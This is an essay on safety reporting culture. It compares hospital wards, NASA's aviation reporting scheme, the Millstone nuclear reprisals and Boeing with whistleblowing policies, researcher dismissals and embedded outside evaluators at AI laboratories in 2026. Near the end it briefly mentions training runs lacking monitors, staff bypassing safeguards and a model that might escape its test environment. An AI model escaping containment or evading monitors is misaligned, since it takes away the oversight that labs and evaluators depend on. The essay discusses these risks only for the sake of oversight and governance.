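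With only eight units, a correlation must be stronger than about .7 to be distinguished from chance. Units that give more drugs to sicker patients also have more opportunities for error. The interviews make differences in reporting the most plausible explanation for the tenfold gap, but they do not show how much of the gap came from reporting.

A manager can avoid the problem by comparing reports with something staff cannot withhold, such as an outsider's review of randomly chosen patient records. If reports rise while the reviewer finds no more errors than before, staff have probably become more willing to report errors. BP's executives were reassured by a low injury rate but had no such comparison for process safety.

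Edmondson found these differences between units of the same hospital. She told Harvard Magazine that she was describing small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and the influence of particular doctors and nurse managers. This fits Zohar's finding that workers judge how much safety really matters largely from their own supervisor. An executive who promises to welcome bad news should therefore expect some teams to believe the promise and others not to.

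### Reporting to someone who cannot punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* says that United warned its own pilots, but other airlines never heard about the near miss. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, also knew of the near miss but had no way to pass the lesson on, according to slides by Linda Connell (2016), who directed the reporting scheme that followed.

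The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason to distrust it, since the agency that received their admissions could also suspend their licences. In April 1976 the FAA and NASA agreed that NASA, which has no power over pilots, would receive the reports instead. Connell told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that naming NASA as the recipient helped build the trust the scheme needed.

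Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants report incidents to NASA, which removes the names of people and companies and looks for hazards that others should know about. The FAA promises not to use the reports for discipline, according to NASA (2021). It also offers limited immunity, so a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

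The FAA funds the scheme, but NASA pays for its director. NASA (2017) presents this arrangement as a guarantee of independence and confidentiality. In 1979 the head of the FAA proposed narrowing the immunity, then partly backed down after aviation groups and a congressional subcommittee objected. People had filed more than 1.3 million reports by 2016.

NASA regards the reports as a way to detect hazards and form hypotheses. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is, the same problem Edmondson encountered. NASA also says the scheme is not a whistleblowing or enforcement system. The scheme suits a pilot who misread an altitude and wants others to avoid the same mistake, but a mechanic whose manager orders him to falsify records needs protection from that manager, which NASA's analysts cannot provide.

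### Reprisals at Millstone and doubts at Boeing

At Millstone, a nuclear plant with three reactors in Waterford, Connecticut, staff spoke up and managers punished some of them. In December 1995 a Department of Labor judge found that the plant's operator and a contractor had discriminated against a worker for raising safety concerns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1996) proposed a fine of $100,000, about what a reactor at Diablo Canyon, another nuclear plant, earned every hour.

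The plant's other troubles gave the regulator more leverage. According to NEI Magazine, the NRC put all three reactors on its watch list in January 1996, two had shut down over equipment problems by March, and from July the plant needed the NRC's permission to restart. In October an independent review for the NRC (1996) blamed the work environment and management failures for the continuing problems with employees' concerns. The NRC then ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to produce a plan for handling those concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan.

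The company had to submit this plan before restarting any reactor (NRC, 1998). The order therefore made the plant's income depend on how the company treated its staff, whereas the proposed fine had barely affected that income. The order was still in force in January 1999, when Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, advised the commissioners on whether to close it. Two reactors eventually restarted, and the company retired the third.

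The NRC also had trouble listening to workers. Its inspector general questioned how it had handled complaints that Northeast Utilities had dismissed some workers in 1996 for raising concerns, and the agency's chairman responded by appointing a judge to lead a new inquiry, according to NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999). Establishing reprisal took years in other cases too. NRC (2000) describes action the agency took in April 1999 against five managers over the treatment of three employees between 1993 and 1995, and a review of that action that lasted until January 2000. During those years, the employees' colleagues could conclude that speaking up was dangerous.

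People may keep quiet even when no reprisal has been proven. In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max had killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture by an expert panel. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, described a "disconnect" on safety between senior management and other staff.

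Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf were among those who questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Koenig (2024) reported that safety procedures and training that kept changing also confused staff. The panel, as quoted by The Air Current, did not find "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's own descriptions.

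Boeing had reporting systems, so an executive who asked whether staff could raise concerns would have been told yes. The panel had to ask staff whether they would use those systems. Its findings do not show how many warnings Boeing missed, because nobody can count the reports that staff were too afraid to make.

### Raising concerns at AI laboratories

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former staff from the promise. Until then, former staff had a large financial reason to stay silent about problems, even though they no longer needed a manager's approval to speak.

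OpenAI had introduced an anonymous reporting line the month before. According to a note by OpenAI (2026), the company still prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which it published with that note, bans retaliation and allows staff to contact government authorities without telling the company first. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier developer, at a time when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

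OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. If someone reports fraud, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assign an investigator and give an update within 30 days. If someone reports that a model is unsafe, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation, and its policy sets no deadline. This process is reasonable when colleagues honestly disagree about a risk, which no investigator could settle, but it is less helpful to an engineer who believes a manager ignored an alert.

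California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report what they receive to officers and directors at least every quarter, so that these warnings don't depend on each layer of management passing them on.

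SB 53's protection is narrow. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and an engineer who notices that some training jobs lack a monitor may struggle to link the gap to harm on that scale. Other California law protects people who report violations of law to the authorities. But neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy explicitly protects someone who takes a concern to an independent evaluator such as METR, which is not a public authority.

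Staff can also raise concerns as a group. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of the signatories, roughly a third, worked at OpenAI. Signing alongside a thousand others is safer than sending a lone email, and the number gave executives a rough idea of how many of their staff were worried. But executives cannot use a petition about the speed of a whole industry to identify which safeguard has stopped working.

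Some employees speak out after they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI that humans might be unable to control, and was due to testify to New York's city council in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A resignation can get lawmakers' attention, but the company loses someone who was willing to complain.

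### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, reporting that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of July's Hugging Face incident.

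OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company did not explain what the three researchers had shared.

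The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that they had not leaked to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

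The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and an investigator could find such a disclosure in messages that a researcher regarded as ordinary work. A company also has legitimate secrets to protect when it gives an evaluator access. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the messages and the rule they allegedly broke.

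Other staff are affected whoever is right. A researcher who has to answer a question from METR next week needs to know which answers are allowed, and OpenAI's public statement gave no guidance on this. Some will probably say less. If reports of problems then fall, executives should not take that as good news, given Edmondson's findings on hospital wards. The company's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that received the letter, could ask an independent lawyer to review the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets, much as the NRC asked a judge to re-examine the Millstone dismissals.

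### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the July incident does support it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

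The arrangements can be compared with those for the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at each US nuclear plant. The federal government employs them and rotates them to other sites after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Plants must give them the same access as regular employees and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) instead uses bank examiners as its analogy for the METR staff the company has admitted.

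| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | Federal government | METR | Transluce |
| Access | Like a plant employee's, unannounced | "Employee-like" | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Public inspection reports | METR's own reports, with no company veto | Transluce's own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
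| Redaction | The NRC decides what to withhold | Anthropic can require it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Power to stop work | The NRC can order a shutdown | None | None |

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Both that article and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) report that the company cannot veto what they publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had already spent eleven weeks there from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment for that work.

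METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its judgement about that evidence.

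METR could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its models was low in mid-July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee with the same view could have told a manager, but probably could not have published it.

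OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but judges that it breaks that promise. Safety researchers made similar complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

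The terms have strengths. Transluce can reveal which of its requests OpenAI refused, and it expects broader access in early 2027. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so directors will see findings that the public cannot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI and had the right to explain publicly what limited their work.

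One of Apollo's conditions is that it may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely bypass a safeguard, and no log proves it, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

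A resident inspector who finds a serious fault at a nuclear plant cannot shut down the reactor, but can call an agency that can. METR's staff cannot stop a model either. They can call Anthropic's managers and, if that fails, publish their findings. Publicity may put strong pressure on a company that wants customers and political goodwill, but it takes days or weeks to work, and a model that has escaped its test environment may need to be stopped within minutes. Evaluators could be more useful if each agreement entitled them to demand a pause until a named executive had answered in writing.

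The agreements also leave gaps between companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced anything like the aviation scheme. Under such a scheme, an engineer could report a near miss to a body with no power to punish, which would remove the names and warn other laboratories. Without one, a laboratory could have an accident that another had already narrowly avoided, as happened with TWA and United. Trade secrets make such a scheme harder to run than in aviation, where airlines do not compete over how to read a clearance. But a laboratory could describe a monitor's failure to stop a run without revealing how it trains its models.

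No AI laboratory appears to have published a safety climate survey of its staff, although some may run them privately. BP's refineries and California's electricity companies have had such surveys. At AI laboratories, the public evidence on safety culture comes mostly from executives, who tend to rate it generously, and from people who have resigned or lost their jobs, who are unlikely to be typical. Surveyors could ask researchers and executives the same question, such as whether someone who paused a training run over a false alarm would suffer for it, and publish the gap between their answers. Staff would be more likely to answer honestly if an outside body ran the survey. METR is well placed to do this at Anthropic, but the rule on conversations with employees at OpenAI might prevent Apollo from publishing the results without the company's agreement.
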